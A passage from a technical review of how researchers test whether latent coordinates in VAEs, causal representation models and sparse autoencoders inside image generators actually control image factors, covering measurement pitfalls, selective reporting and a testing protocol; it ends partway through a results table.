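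Yang and colleagues tested CausalVAE on the pendulum by setting one factor's code to 0 for several images and decoding the changed codes. Setting the pendulum's angle gave nearly the same angle in every picture, and the shadows changed to match. In a comparison VAE with the same labels but no causal layer, changing the code for an effect such as the shadow sometimes did nothing to the picture.

In similar tests on CelebA, changing the smile also changed whether the mouth was open, but opening the mouth did not add a smile. Changing gender affected the beard, but changing the beard did not change gender. In CausalGAN, an earlier model that needs the causal graph in advance, changing the beard also changed gender.

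These results are all example pictures made from training images. Nobody used an attribute predictor to count how often the edits worked. The paper's numbers measure the association between the code and the labels, and the causal layer added little to it. On the pendulum, CausalVAE had a MIC of 95.1, against 93.8 for the VAE with labels but no causal layer, a difference smaller than either standard error. On a second artificial dataset, of water flowing from a cup, the VAE without the causal layer scored higher, 75.5 to 72.1.

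CausalVAE also needed a label for every factor in every training image. Yang and colleagues call this weak supervision because the model learns the graph rather than being given it. But before the model learns to encode images, it fits the graph to the labels by predicting each label from the others, so the graph starts as a description of how the labels vary together.

Shen and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of intervention in DEAR on held-out images. Moving the coordinate for the pendulum's angle changed only the angle, unless they also recomputed its effects, in which case the shadow changed too. With faces, raising the smile coordinate alone left the mouth unchanged, but recomputing the effects opened the mouth. A β-VAE trained with the same labels changed the smile and the mouth together.

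DEAR can learn from as few as about 100 labelled images, though less well. It also needs prior knowledge of the graph, either an ordering of the factors from causes to effects or a list of arrows that includes all the true ones. For these pictures, the researchers gave it the true graph. The shadow followed the pendulum, but the graph already included the arrow from the pendulum to the shadow, so the model had to learn only the strength of the effect.

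Unlike the original pendulum data, DEAR's version has random shadows in a fifth of the images, to imitate disturbances in the environment. DEAR's generator had therefore trained on some shadows that don't match the light, so a plain traversal was less likely to give it a code unlike any seen in training.

### Setting a cause and setting an effect

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) tests a different kind of model on the pendulum images. An experimenter changes labelled factors, the model recomputes their effects using a known causal graph, and an image generator edits the picture to match. Separate predictors then estimate the four factors from each edited picture, and the table gives their average errors. Because the experimenter changes the labels directly, this tests whether effects are passed on correctly but not what an autoencoder's coordinates represent.

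| Factor set by hand | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Light position | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Shadow length | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.489 | 0.041 |
| Shadow position | 0.259 | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.336 |

When the experimenter set a cause, all four factors ended up close to their correct values. When the experimenter set an effect, the shadow's length or position was off from the requested value by roughly ten times as much. Setting the shadow's position also disturbed the pendulum, which should have stayed still.

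A likely reason is that the training images contain no shadows that contradict the light. The predictors may have the same weakness, because one that estimates the pendulum's angle partly from the shadow would get the angle wrong in such an image. Some of the pendulum's apparent movement could therefore be measurement error.

When the experimenter set the shadow's position, CausalDiffAE, an earlier model in the same comparison, had an error of 0.034 for the pendulum and 0.471 for the shadow's position. A test of the asymmetry therefore has to measure both errors.

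### LANCA: learning the causes without labels

In December 2025, Ong, Lim and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*. Their model, LANCA, relies on the assumption that noise is simply added to the effect of the causes:

$$z_i=f_i(\text{causes of }z_i)+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\text{ independent of those causes}$$

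The assumption that a factor's causes don't affect the size of its noise restricts how a coordinate can distort the factor. Suppose a coordinate stores the cube of the shadow's position. A small disturbance to the shadow then changes the coordinate more when the shadow is far from the centre. The size of the noise therefore depends on the light and the pendulum, which breaks the assumption. Ong and colleagues prove that a coordinate for a factor with causes can differ from that factor only by a shift and a change of scale. The proof assumes that the model has already found the right graph and that no coordinate mixes several factors.

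They also prove that mixing can remove every arrow from the graph. In the small example, a code could store the positions of the light and the weight, but store only the shadow's deviation of 0.1 from its predicted position. These three numbers are independent, so the code satisfies the assumption with no arrows, and the decoder can still compute the shadow. In a plain traversal of this code, moving the light moves the shadow, and changing the deviation moves the shadow but not the light. A model can therefore show the expected asymmetry between causes and effects without having learned any graph.

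LANCA uses an encoder without random noise, because a VAE's noise would mix with the noise terms the model has to recover. Training pushes these noise terms to be independent and requires the decoder to reconstruct each image from the recomputed factors as well as from the original code. Ong and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the shadow in the pendulum data to fit the assumption. They averaged the results over ten runs.

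| Model | Wrong arrows, pendulum | Information about the matching factor, pendulum | Wrong arrows, water | Information about the matching factor, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANCA | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.3 | 1.12 |
| CausalVAE without labels | 5.3 | 1.01 | 4.9 | 0.38 |
| CausalVAE with labels | 7.4 | 2.01 | 5.8 | 2.22 |

The number of wrong arrows is the number that would have to be added, removed or reversed to get the true graph. LANCA has the fewest, and Ong and colleagues suggest that its assumptions can replace labels in simple scenes. But the true pendulum graph has four arrows, from each of two causes to each of two effects, so a graph with no arrows would also score 4. The water graph that Yang and colleagues give has three arrows, so an empty graph would beat every model in the table there. Another measure counts the pairs of factors for which a graph implies the wrong effect. On this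 measure, LANCA averages 5.5 for the pendulum, and an empty graph would score 6.

Labels also roughly doubled the information that the coordinates carried about their factors. LANCA also relied partly on labels, since the researchers used the true factors to choose its settings.

The evidence for this asymmetry is again pictures. When the researchers varied the light in LANCA, the shadow changed and the pendulum stayed still. When they moved the shadow, the light did not change and the scene became physically impossible. The comparison β-VAE produced only ordinary scenes. The researchers conclude that LANCA learned the mechanism behind the images, but the erased graph in their proof could produce similar pictures.

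They also tested LANCA on CANDLE, a set of realistic rendered scenes in which the factors are correlated but don't cause one another. LANCA had the best score, 0.80, on Suter and colleagues' test of the encoder. It scored only 0.061 on a separate measure of whether changing the code changes the picture as expected, about the same as the β-VAE's 0.062.

### Does the graph describe the world?

An arrow between two coordinates may reflect how the encoder and decoder split the computation, and it may also reflect how the images were collected. When Shen and colleagues gave DEAR only an ordering of the factors for CelebA, it learned a strong arrow from youth to gender. Youth does not cause gender, and they suspect the arrow comes from bias in how the photographs were selected.

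Accurate pictures don't prove that the assumed causal graph is correct. *Causal-Adapter* also compares the true pendulum graph with a wrong one and with no graph. After a change to the light, the error in the shadow's position was 0.033 with either graph and 0.155 with none. The error in its length was 0.051 with the true graph, 0.104 with the wrong one and 0.235 with none. Without the other results for comparison, those for the wrong graph would give little reason to doubt it.

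Labels resolve part of the objection. A coordinate that has to match the shadow's labelled position can't store only a deviation of 0.1. But labels can't correct a biased collection of photographs, and they often don't determine the direction of an arrow, because different causal graphs can imply the same pattern of correlations.

Changing the scene itself provides better evidence about which factor causes which. In October 2026, Ding, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, using labelled images of simulated dominoes. They added either images taken after setting one factor to a known value or the same number of ordinary images. With 1,800 or 3,600 extra images, the interventions recovered the true causal graph, while the ordinary images left six edges without a direction.

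To predict the picture after a new intervention, Ding and colleagues keep the estimated noise terms, recompute the downstream factors and decode, much as DEAR does. They add a correction that matches the encoder's outputs to the values actually set in the scene. On harder tasks, their graphs still had nine wrong arrows for a scene with a spring and four for a robot pushing objects. They warn that one image may not be enough to determine the noise terms.

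A method can fail outside a simulator even when it has data from real interventions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested a method that learns factors and their graph from interventions, without labels. They used a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The method received 60,000 images, including 10,000 from an intervention on each factor.

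On simulated images of the tunnel, the mean correlation between the learned coordinates and the true factors was 0.89, and the graph had two errors. On real photographs, the correlation fell to 0.29, the graph had 7.6 errors on average, and the five runs gave very different graphs. A simple model trained with labels could recover all five factors from the photographs, so they contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to noise from the light and the camera, which the simulator left out.

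## How can measurement and reporting mislead?

A researcher can choose the right intervention and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The measurement may miss a real change or register one that didn't occur, and the published images may be better than typical results. It is also harder than it seems to interpret a coordinate when changing it has no effect on the decoded output.

### Coordinates that do nothing

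Training a VAE can switch a coordinate off. This is called posterior collapse, because the distribution that the encoder outputs for each image collapses onto the prior. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, explains it through the encoder's standard deviation σ for one coordinate. The slope of the training objective with respect to σ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\sigma}=r+\frac1\sigma-\sigma$$

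Here r is the contribution of the reconstruction term, which is normally negative because noise makes the reconstruction worse. The other two terms come from the KL penalty and push σ up towards 1. If r shrinks towards zero faster than this push does as σ approaches 1, nothing stops σ from reaching 1. As the coordinate gets noisier, it also becomes less useful to the decoder, which then relies on it less, so r shrinks further. If the pooled codes match the prior, a coordinate carries about −log σ nats of information, which is 2.3 nats at σ = 0.1 and 0.1 nats at σ = 0.9.

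Demisse counts a coordinate as inactive if the variance of its mean across the images is at most 0.01. λ-VAE reduces the noise added to the code but computes the KL penalty from the original σ.

| Images | Coordinates | Inactive, ordinary VAE | Inactive, λ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 30 | 13 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 512 | 173 | 0 |
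| Faces (CelebA) | 1,024 | 39 | 0 |

Keeping every coordinate active can move the aggregate posterior away from the prior. This happened on Omniglot at the setting that gave the best reconstructions, and codes drawn from the prior decoded to worse pictures. A sweep from −3 to 3 would then poorly match the values the encoder produces.

Collapse can also depend on a setting unrelated to which factors vary: the decoder's variance, which is the amount of pixel noise the model assumes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for collapse in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. The code collapses when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance of the images along the direction in which they vary most. The same images can therefore give an informative code at one noise setting and an empty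 one at another.

If changing a coordinate has no effect on the output, the decoder isn't using that coordinate, at least over the values tested. The factor being tested may still be encoded elsewhere in the code, or in the same coordinate. Two measurements help separate these cases. The variance of the encoder's mean for the coordinate shows whether the encoder puts information there, and the decoder's slope with respect to the coordinate, averaged over images, shows whether the output depends on it. A coordinate with high variance and a slope near zero holds information that the decoder doesn't use.

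A model's overall fit to the data doesn't measure how much its decoder depends on the code. Demisse compared two models whose decoders generate each pixel partly from the pixels already generated, so they can work without much of the code. Their fits were almost identical, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but their decoders' total sensitivity to the code differed by a factor of 6.2.

Free bits is a common remedy during training. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the method as no longer penalising a coordinate once its KL divergence falls below a threshold, so each coordinate can keep a small amount of information. But the method doesn't determine which factor that information will describe.

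Disentanglement scores can also hide a missing factor. Kim and Mnih show that their β-VAE ignored orientation but still got 100 per cent on the score of Higgins and colleagues, with shape left out of the test. The model had three active coordinates, for horizontal position, vertical position and size. If all three differ within the image pairs, the score's classifier can identify orientation as the shared factor by elimination. Kim and Mnih's own score prevents this because its classifier uses only which coordinate varies least, relative to its usual spread, and the model has no coordinate for orientation.

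### Pixel distance

Pixel distance depends on how much of the picture a factor affects. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, measured this on dSprites by comparing pairs of images that differ in only one factor.

| Factor changed | Average squared difference per pixel |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.058 |
| Vertical position | 0.057 |
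| Size | 0.025 |
| Shape | 0.022 |
| Orientation | 0.017 |

A coordinate that controls orientation perfectly will therefore seem less than a third as powerful as one that controls position. The imbalance can be much larger with a coloured background, because a slight change of wall colour alters thousands of pixels, while moving a small object alters only a few dozen.

One remedy is to divide each effect by the typical difference for the factor that changed. For example, if changing a coordinate gives an average squared difference of 0.0085, that is 15 per cent of the typical difference for horizontal position but 50 per cent for orientation. This requires knowing which factor changed, so it can't replace measuring the factor itself.

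Pixel distance also stops increasing once an object has moved clear of its old position. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset around this problem, with a red, a green and a blue square on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels. Each square is 8 pixels wide and moves in steps of 8 pixels. Every move turns off 64 values in the square's colour channel and turns on 64 others, so the pixel distance is the same whether the square moves one step or right across the picture.

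This affects training as well as evaluation. The noise in a VAE's code makes the decoder confuse images whose codes are close together, so training tends to give images neighbouring codes if confusing them adds little reconstruction error. On dSprites, a small movement changes few pixels, so the codes end up ordered by position. With the three squares, every wrong position produces the same error. Neither a β-VAE nor a model trained on pairs of related images separated the factors, and changing one coordinate of the β-VAE's code had no recognisable effect. The scores improved when Michlo and colleagues made the steps small enough for neighbouring positions to overlap, or kept the original steps and added a second reconstruction error computed on heavily blurred images. Blurring spreads each square over a wide area, so the overlap between two positions shrinks gradually as the distance between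 them grows.

The same blurring could make pixel distance a better measure of movement after an intervention. Michlo and colleagues also conclude that VAEs separate factors in the standard datasets largely by accident, because the pixel differences happen to follow the factors. If so, a good score on dSprites is weak evidence that a VAE will separate factors in images where pixel differences don't follow them.

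### Attribute predictors

An attribute predictor avoids these problems by estimating the factor itself, but it can rely on the wrong cues. If a lipstick predictor trained on CelebA relies partly on eye makeup, it might score an edit that darkens the eyes as adding lipstick.

A predictor's output can also count an edit as successful when no person would. A tiny, carefully chosen disturbance can reverse a classifier's output without visibly altering the picture, and the risk grows when the editing method uses a classifier to steer the edit. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, compare such a method, L-DVCE, with their own, C-VCE, which changes labelled concepts inside an image generator. Both add smiles to photographs of faces.

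| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds the requested smile | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Face detector fails on the edited picture | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Distance from real images (sFID, lower is better) | 11.65 | 11.42 |
| Average pixel change | 0.023 | 0.016 |

At these settings, L-DVCE scores better on the classifier, though its pictures sometimes have glowing teeth or plastic-looking skin. When Oueslati and colleagues pushed L-DVCE until the classifier labeled every picture as smiling, sFID rose above 24, more than twice its value in the table. Someone who reported only the classifier results would have ranked this setting best.

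They also asked both methods to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The classifier found a beard in 75 per cent of L-DVCE's pictures and 1 per cent of C-VCE's, though many of L-DVCE's beards looked pasted on. Oueslati and colleagues count C-VCE's result as a strength because the method doesn't produce images that contradict the data. But C-VCE failed as a way to control the image, because the requested change almost never appeared. Measuring only realism would not reveal this failure, because a method can produce realistic pictures by leaving them nearly unchanged.

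A check that a factor stayed the same can miss an edit that exaggerates it. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, called attribute amplification, in which edits exaggerate features nobody asked to change. In its examples, a strong request for a smile also made a person look older and added glasses. If an edit makes a woman's face look more typically female, a sex predictor will recognise her sex more easily than before. A report that checks only whether the predicted sex still matches would count this as perfect preservation.

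The cause they identify is a technique called guidance, which strengthens an image generator's response to its labels. A diffusion model draws a picture by repeatedly estimating and removing noise, and guidance exaggerates the difference between its estimates with and without the labels. The usual version applies one weight to all the labels, including those that describe what should stay the same. Xia and colleagues split the labels into groups, each with its own weight:

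$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+\sum_m\omega_m\big[\epsilon(c_m)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here ε(∅) is the noise estimate without labels, ε(c_m) is the estimate using only the labels in group m, and ω_m is that group's weight. The experimenter can give a high weight to smiling and a lower one to age and sex.

They scored the results by the change in AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised the AUROC of attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 percentage points. Separate weights reduced that rise to 0.6 points, while the AUROC for sex still rose by 7.6 points. A hierarchical VAE that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had trained against attribute predictors raised the AUROC of the attributes that should have stayed the same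 by 9.0 points. That training was meant to make edits more effective, but it caused this amplification.

These figures also come from classifiers, so the edits may still contain artefacts that the classifiers accept. But Xia and colleagues found that separate weights also made edits to faces easier to reverse and brought the pictures closer to real ones, and neither of those measurements uses an attribute predictor. The method requires knowing beforehand which attributes the edit should affect.

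Running the predictor on the unchanged reconstructions first gives a baseline. If it detects a smile in 20 of 100 reconstructions of neutral faces before the intervention and in 75 after it, the intervention has added a net 55 smiles, not 75. A second predictor, trained on images in which smiling and the features correlated with it vary separately, would show whether the result depends on those features instead of the smile.

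### Re-encoding

Re-encoding uses the model's own encoder to measure the decoder's output, so the latent response matrix of Leeb and colleagues can't show a change that the encoder doesn't detect. For example, if the encoder is insensitive to orientation, changing the size coordinate might both enlarge and tilt a heart, but the matrix would show only the change in size.

A model can pass the test misleadingly even when its encoder misses nothing. The mixed dot code described earlier stores the sum and difference of position and brightness, and decoding and re-encoding returns every code exactly. Its latent response matrix therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, as if each coordinate controlled a separate factor. But changing either coordinate changes both the dot's position and its brightness. The matrix shows that the coordinates are separate from each other, but not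 that they match the factors. Leeb and colleagues' version with labels would expose the mixing, because both coordinates would respond to both factors.

Encoding real images that differ in only one factor can reveal an encoder's blind spots. If the codes barely move, re-encoding can't detect changes in that factor. Another model's encoder helps only if it has different blind spots. Two β-VAEs trained on dSprites, for example, may both drop orientation, since it has the smallest effect on the pixels. Measuring the factor directly from the decoded image is safer where possible. On dSprites, the number of white pixels gives the size of a known shape.

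### Choosing what to show

A figure with five tidy traversals may come from a model with thirty coordinates and show only the clearest rows, from a favourable starting image and the best of many training runs. Readers can't tell whether the missing rows also changed the same factors.

Disentanglement scores can disagree with what traversals show. Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, trained six kinds of VAE on simple rendered images from MPI3D and computed five disentanglement scores for each. They divided each score by the highest value any model achieved, then added up the results for each model. The β-TC-VAE came first with 4.71 and DIP-VAE-II last with 4.02. But in the traversals, DIP-VAE-II seemed promising and had the fewest ignored coordinates, while no model had truly separated the factors. They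 concluded that the scores were inadequate.

The disagreement is real, but it doesn't show that the traversals were right. Abdi and colleagues printed traversals from one random image per model, and they considered their training time too short. The scores in their total also disagree with one another. DIP-VAE-II was last on four of them but second on Kim and Mnih's, 0.003 behind the leader. About 70 per cent of the gap between its total and the β-TC-VAE's comes from one score, IRS, and part of the difference in IRS may reflect how that score treats coordinates that do nothing.

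In an example from Locatello and colleagues, two models trained on 3DShapes, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, seem about equally well separated in their traversals. The FactorVAE has twice the mutual information gap of the DIP-VAE-I (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI score (0.77 against 0.94). A researcher who chose the score after seeing the results could report either model as better.

Researchers have even more freedom when choosing which training run to report. Locatello and colleagues trained every combination of method and penalty strength with 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together accounted for 59 per cent. The seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

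Reporting only the best run can greatly overstate how well a method performs. Suppose a method's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The best of 50 runs will score about 0.72 on average, but the expected score of a new run is still 0.50. Reusing settings that worked elsewhere barely helps. When Locatello and colleagues chose settings using one score on one dataset, then switched to a different score and dataset, those settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in only 52.7 per cent of trials.

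Authors can avoid most of these problems by choosing the starting images at random before looking at any traversal, showing every coordinate, ordered by a rule such as KL divergence, and reporting the spread across all seeds. If they show only one model, the one with the median score is more representative than the best.

### One starting image

The effect of a coordinate may depend on the values of the others. Suppose a decoder draws an object with a width, in pixels, of

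$$w=20+2z_1+2z_1z_2$$

Raising z₁ by 1 changes the object's width by 2 + 2z₂ pixels. If the starting image has z₂ = 0, the object widens by 2 pixels. It widens by 4 if z₂ = 1, stays the same if z₂ = −1 and narrows by 2 if z₂ = −2. Testing only one of these images would suggest a simple rule that doesn't hold for the others.

Averaging over many images doesn't solve the problem by itself. If z₂ follows a standard normal distribution, the object grows by 2 pixels on average but shrinks in about 16 per cent of images. If the formula had no 2z₁ term, the average change would be zero even though almost every object changed size. The report should therefore include the spread of the effect as well as its mean. Plotting the effect against each of the other coordinates would show that it depends on z₂, and sweeping z₁ and z₂ together would confirm it.

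A handful of images can easily miss the exceptions. With ten random starting images, there is an 18 per cent chance that none of them shrinks, and with twenty the chance is 3 per cent. Images chosen to look typical are even more likely to miss the exceptions, because typical images tend to have z₂ near 0.

### A protocol for testing one coordinate

No single measurement covers all of these errors. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) measure composition, effectiveness and reversibility on chest X-rays. They warn that even good results on all three are not evidence of causal validity, because models that fit the same data can make different predictions about what would have happened. The protocol below tests a narrower claim, that coordinate 3 of a code controls object size.

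1. Decide in advance how to change the code, which factors to measure and how large an effect would support the claim. Use one set of images to find the coordinate and another to test it.
2. Run a null intervention on every test image. Measure size and the other factors in both the original and the unchanged reconstruction.
3. Change coordinate 3 in at least twenty randomly chosen starting images, and more if the effect varies widely. Repeat this in several models trained from different seeds. The coordinate for size will usually have a different number in each model, so find it again by the same rule.
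4. As a control, change randomly chosen coordinates by the same number of their own standard deviations. Draw them from the active coordinates, since almost anything looks powerful next to a dead one. If they alter the measured size as much as coordinate 3 does, the measurement may be picking up general distortion, or many coordinates may affect size.
5. Report the change in size and in every other measured factor, including its direction, its average and its spread across images and seeds. Dividing each change by that factor's normal variation in the data makes the target and non-target effects comparable.
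6. State the range of values tested and where it lies among the encoded values of that coordinate. Check the whole changed code too, for example by its Mahalanobis distance, and report the results for off-distribution codes separately.

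## Do the same tests work on sparse autoencoders inside image generators?

The same tests work, with some changes. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of large text-to-image generators. The autoencoder's decoder outputs activations, so an edit becomes visible only after the rest of the generator has turned them into a picture. A claim that one coordinate controls redness is therefore about the decoder and every later part of the generator together.

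Let h be the activations at one position in the generator, for example 1,280 numbers for one patch of the picture. The autoencoder computes

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{enc}(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}\,z+b=b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training determines the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c. The function σ sets most coordinates to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest positive values. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of coordinate i. Researchers call a coordinate together with its direction a feature, which may or may not match a factor of the picture.

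The code is usually several times longer than the activation vector. The decoder is linear, so adding an amount a to coordinate i moves the reconstruction by a·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the decoder's i-th column, regardless of the other coordinates. If the same edit has different effects on different pictures, the difference comes from the rest of the generator. Tests therefore still need many starting pictures.

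### Two ways to make the edit

To raise coordinate i by a, an experimenter can decode the changed code and put the result in place of the original activation:

$$h'=\hat h+a\,d_i$$

Or the experimenter can keep the original activation and add the direction to it:

$$h'=h+a\,d_i$$

The two results differ by h − ĥ, the residual that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose h is (3.0, 1.0), its reconstruction ĥ is (2.6, 0.8) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). With a = 1, replacement gives (3.2, 1.6) and addition gives (3.6, 1.8). With a = 0, a null intervention, replacement still changes the activation to (2.6, 0.8), while addition leaves it unchanged.

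Sometimes the experimenter wants to set a feature to a particular value, such as zero, and the amount to add then depends on its present value. In that case one can change the code from z to z′, decode it and put the residual back:

$$h'=W_{dec}\,z'+b+(h-\hat h)=h+W_{dec}(z'-z)$$

This removes the reconstruction error from the edit. Anyone who uses plain replacement should at least compare the result with the picture generated from ĥ, as with the decoded baseline for a VAE. That comparison isolates the edit's effect less well, because the later layers aren't linear and may respond differently to the same direction when the residual is missing.

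### Switching features on and off in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024, since revised), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders inside SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that turns noise into a picture in one to four steps. Eleven blocks of its network take in the text prompt, and each adds an update to a running representation of the picture. The researchers removed the blocks one at a time, picked the four that mattered most, and trained one autoencoder on the updates from each. An update covers a grid of 16 by 16 positions, and every position uses the same 5,120 features.

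To switch a feature on, they add its direction d to the update Δ:

$$\Delta'_{xy}=\Delta_{xy}+A_{xy}\,d$$

A is a map of the feature's strength across the image, so a user can paint a tiger texture onto a pirate's face without changing the background. Negative strengths switch the feature off.

They add directions to avoid reconstruction error, and they also measured how large that error can be. For the measurements in the table, they replaced a block's update with its reconstruction and made no edits, using autoencoders with ten active features per position.

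| Block | Apparent role | Variance explained | Change in the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 73.7% | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 58.8% | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 64.2% | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | Colour and texture | 67.1% | 0.15 |

The autoencoder that explained the most variance also altered the picture most, probably because small errors in the composition block can shift the whole layout. So explained variance is a poor guide to how much replacement will alter a picture.

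Surkov and colleagues tested features in down.2.1 one at a time. A language model that accepts images wrote a caption for each feature after seeing pictures that strongly activated it. The researchers then ran the generator with an empty prompt and replaced the block's whole update with that one feature. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well pictures matched the feature's caption. The average score was 0.19 for the generated pictures, 0.21 for pictures that activated the feature without intervention, and 0.12 for random pictures. On average, switching on a feature in this block produces roughly what normally activates it.

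This isn't true of mid.0, where many features respond to something recognisable, such as people in the background, but editing them has very subtle effects.

To measure how far an edit spreads, they also scaled each feature in proportion to its activation at each position. At a strength of 5, up.0.1 features changed pixels by an average of 68.6 where they were active and 21.9 elsewhere, on a scale that runs to 765. For down.2.1 features, which affect composition, the figures were 101.4 and 78.7, so these edits alter nearly the whole image. (The paper's table swaps the labels for the two areas, but its text supports this reading.) The tests also used strengths of −5 and −10. A strength of −1 cancels the feature, and −10 leaves it at −9 times its original value. The encoder never outputs a negative value, so the later layers may receive activations unlike any seen in training.

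In a larger test, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as a bunny and a pig. While generating the bunny, they added the features that were more active in the pig picture and usually subtracted bunny features as well. They compared this with transferring individual neurons and with transferring whole activations, over 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit. For a given amount of change to the original picture, transferring features brought it closer to the new prompt in every category except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared somewhere else. But transferring whole activations was also very effective, and the feature edits approached it as the number of features grew. Some edits changed 160 features at once, so they are weak evidence about what any single feature represents.

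The features also worked in ordinary SDXL, which takes about 25 steps, but there the experimenter has to allow for guidance. Guidance multiplies the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt by a weight ω. Suppose adding a feature shifts either estimate by δ. Adding it to both leaves their difference unchanged, so the guided estimate shifts by only δ. Adding it only to the estimate with the prompt shifts the guided estimate by ωδ, and also subtracting it from the other estimate increases the shift to (2ω − 1)δ. With ω = 5, the three shifts are δ, 5δ and 9δ. When the researchers added the tiger texture to both estimates, it was invisible even at double strength. Subtracting it from the estimate without the prompt worked best.

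### A larger generator and a text encoder

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studies FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters whose activations vary mostly along a few directions. An autoencoder trained on the raw activations explained over 60 per cent of the variance, but more than 99 per cent of its features almost never turned on. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally cut the share of these inactive features to below 30 per cent. Researchers call such features dead, but they differ from dead coordinates in a VAE. The encoder doesn't use them, and nobody knows whether the generator would respond to their directions.

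Adding the direction of a live feature often produced the expected change, but only if the prompt was related to the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Editing at every step caused visible artefacts, so the researchers edited only the first five of seven steps. Subtracting features sometimes worked, but could remove only small details. The evidence is example pictures, with no count of how often the edits succeeded.

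Whether an edit needs a related prompt may depend on the generator or on how the experimenter makes the edit. In SDXL, the tiger-stripe texture worked on a pirate, even though the two are unrelated. Surkov and colleagues also trained an autoencoder at layer 18 of FLUX.1, the layer that Shabalin and colleagues mainly studied, but added the feature again after every later layer. Nobody has compared the two procedures on the same features and prompts.

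Researchers can also edit the prompt's representation before image generation begins. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which turns each word or part of a word into a vector. They strengthened one feature in those vectors and generated the picture as usual. To name the feature, they asked a model that accepts images to describe how four edited pictures differed from the originals. This method suits a test of control because it names the feature by its effect rather than by what activates it.

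They then checked the names on other pictures, using CLIP similarity.

| Picture | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Edited | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Edited | Original prompt plus the feature's name | 0.228 |

The edited pictures matched the longer prompt, which adds the name, better than the original prompt. The difference was statistically significant over 100 pairs but small, at 0.012. The edit lowered similarity to the original prompt by 0.048, four times as much. Olson and colleagues don't report how well the unedited pictures match the longer prompt, so some of the 0.012 could come from the extra word alone. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, was much harder to steer.

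### Finding a feature and then testing it

In September 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, made the gap between interpreting a feature and controlling a picture with it the subject of their study. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders, each with 18,432 features, inside two fast generators called SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Given a request such as "red dress", their method picks a single feature and tests it:

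1. For each feature, find the 64 pictures that activate it most and cut out the patch where it is strongest.
2. Use SigLIP 2, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to turn the patches into vectors, and average them with more weight on stronger activations.
3. Turn the request into a vector and choose the feature whose average is closest.
4. Generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise, adding the feature's decoder direction at every step, but only inside the dress.
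5. Measure how much better the dress matches the request, and how much the rest of the picture changed.

The first three steps use only what activates a feature, and the last two test what it does. A direct search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses of any colour, so the researchers also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" before looking for the closest feature.

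The benchmark has 1,000 cases covering colour, material, pattern, appearance and shape. For comparison, the researchers used a dense direction, which is the difference between the generator's average activations in the target region for the original prompt and for a rewritten one. Computing it requires generating the desired picture first. The table shows averages over 15 autoencoders for each generator, in thousandths. The third generator, SANA, is the slower model that SANA-Sprint is based on. The researchers tested it with SANA-Sprint's features.

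| Generator | Target gain: direct | Target gain: contrastive | Target gain: dense | Outside change: direct | Outside change: contrastive | Outside change: dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
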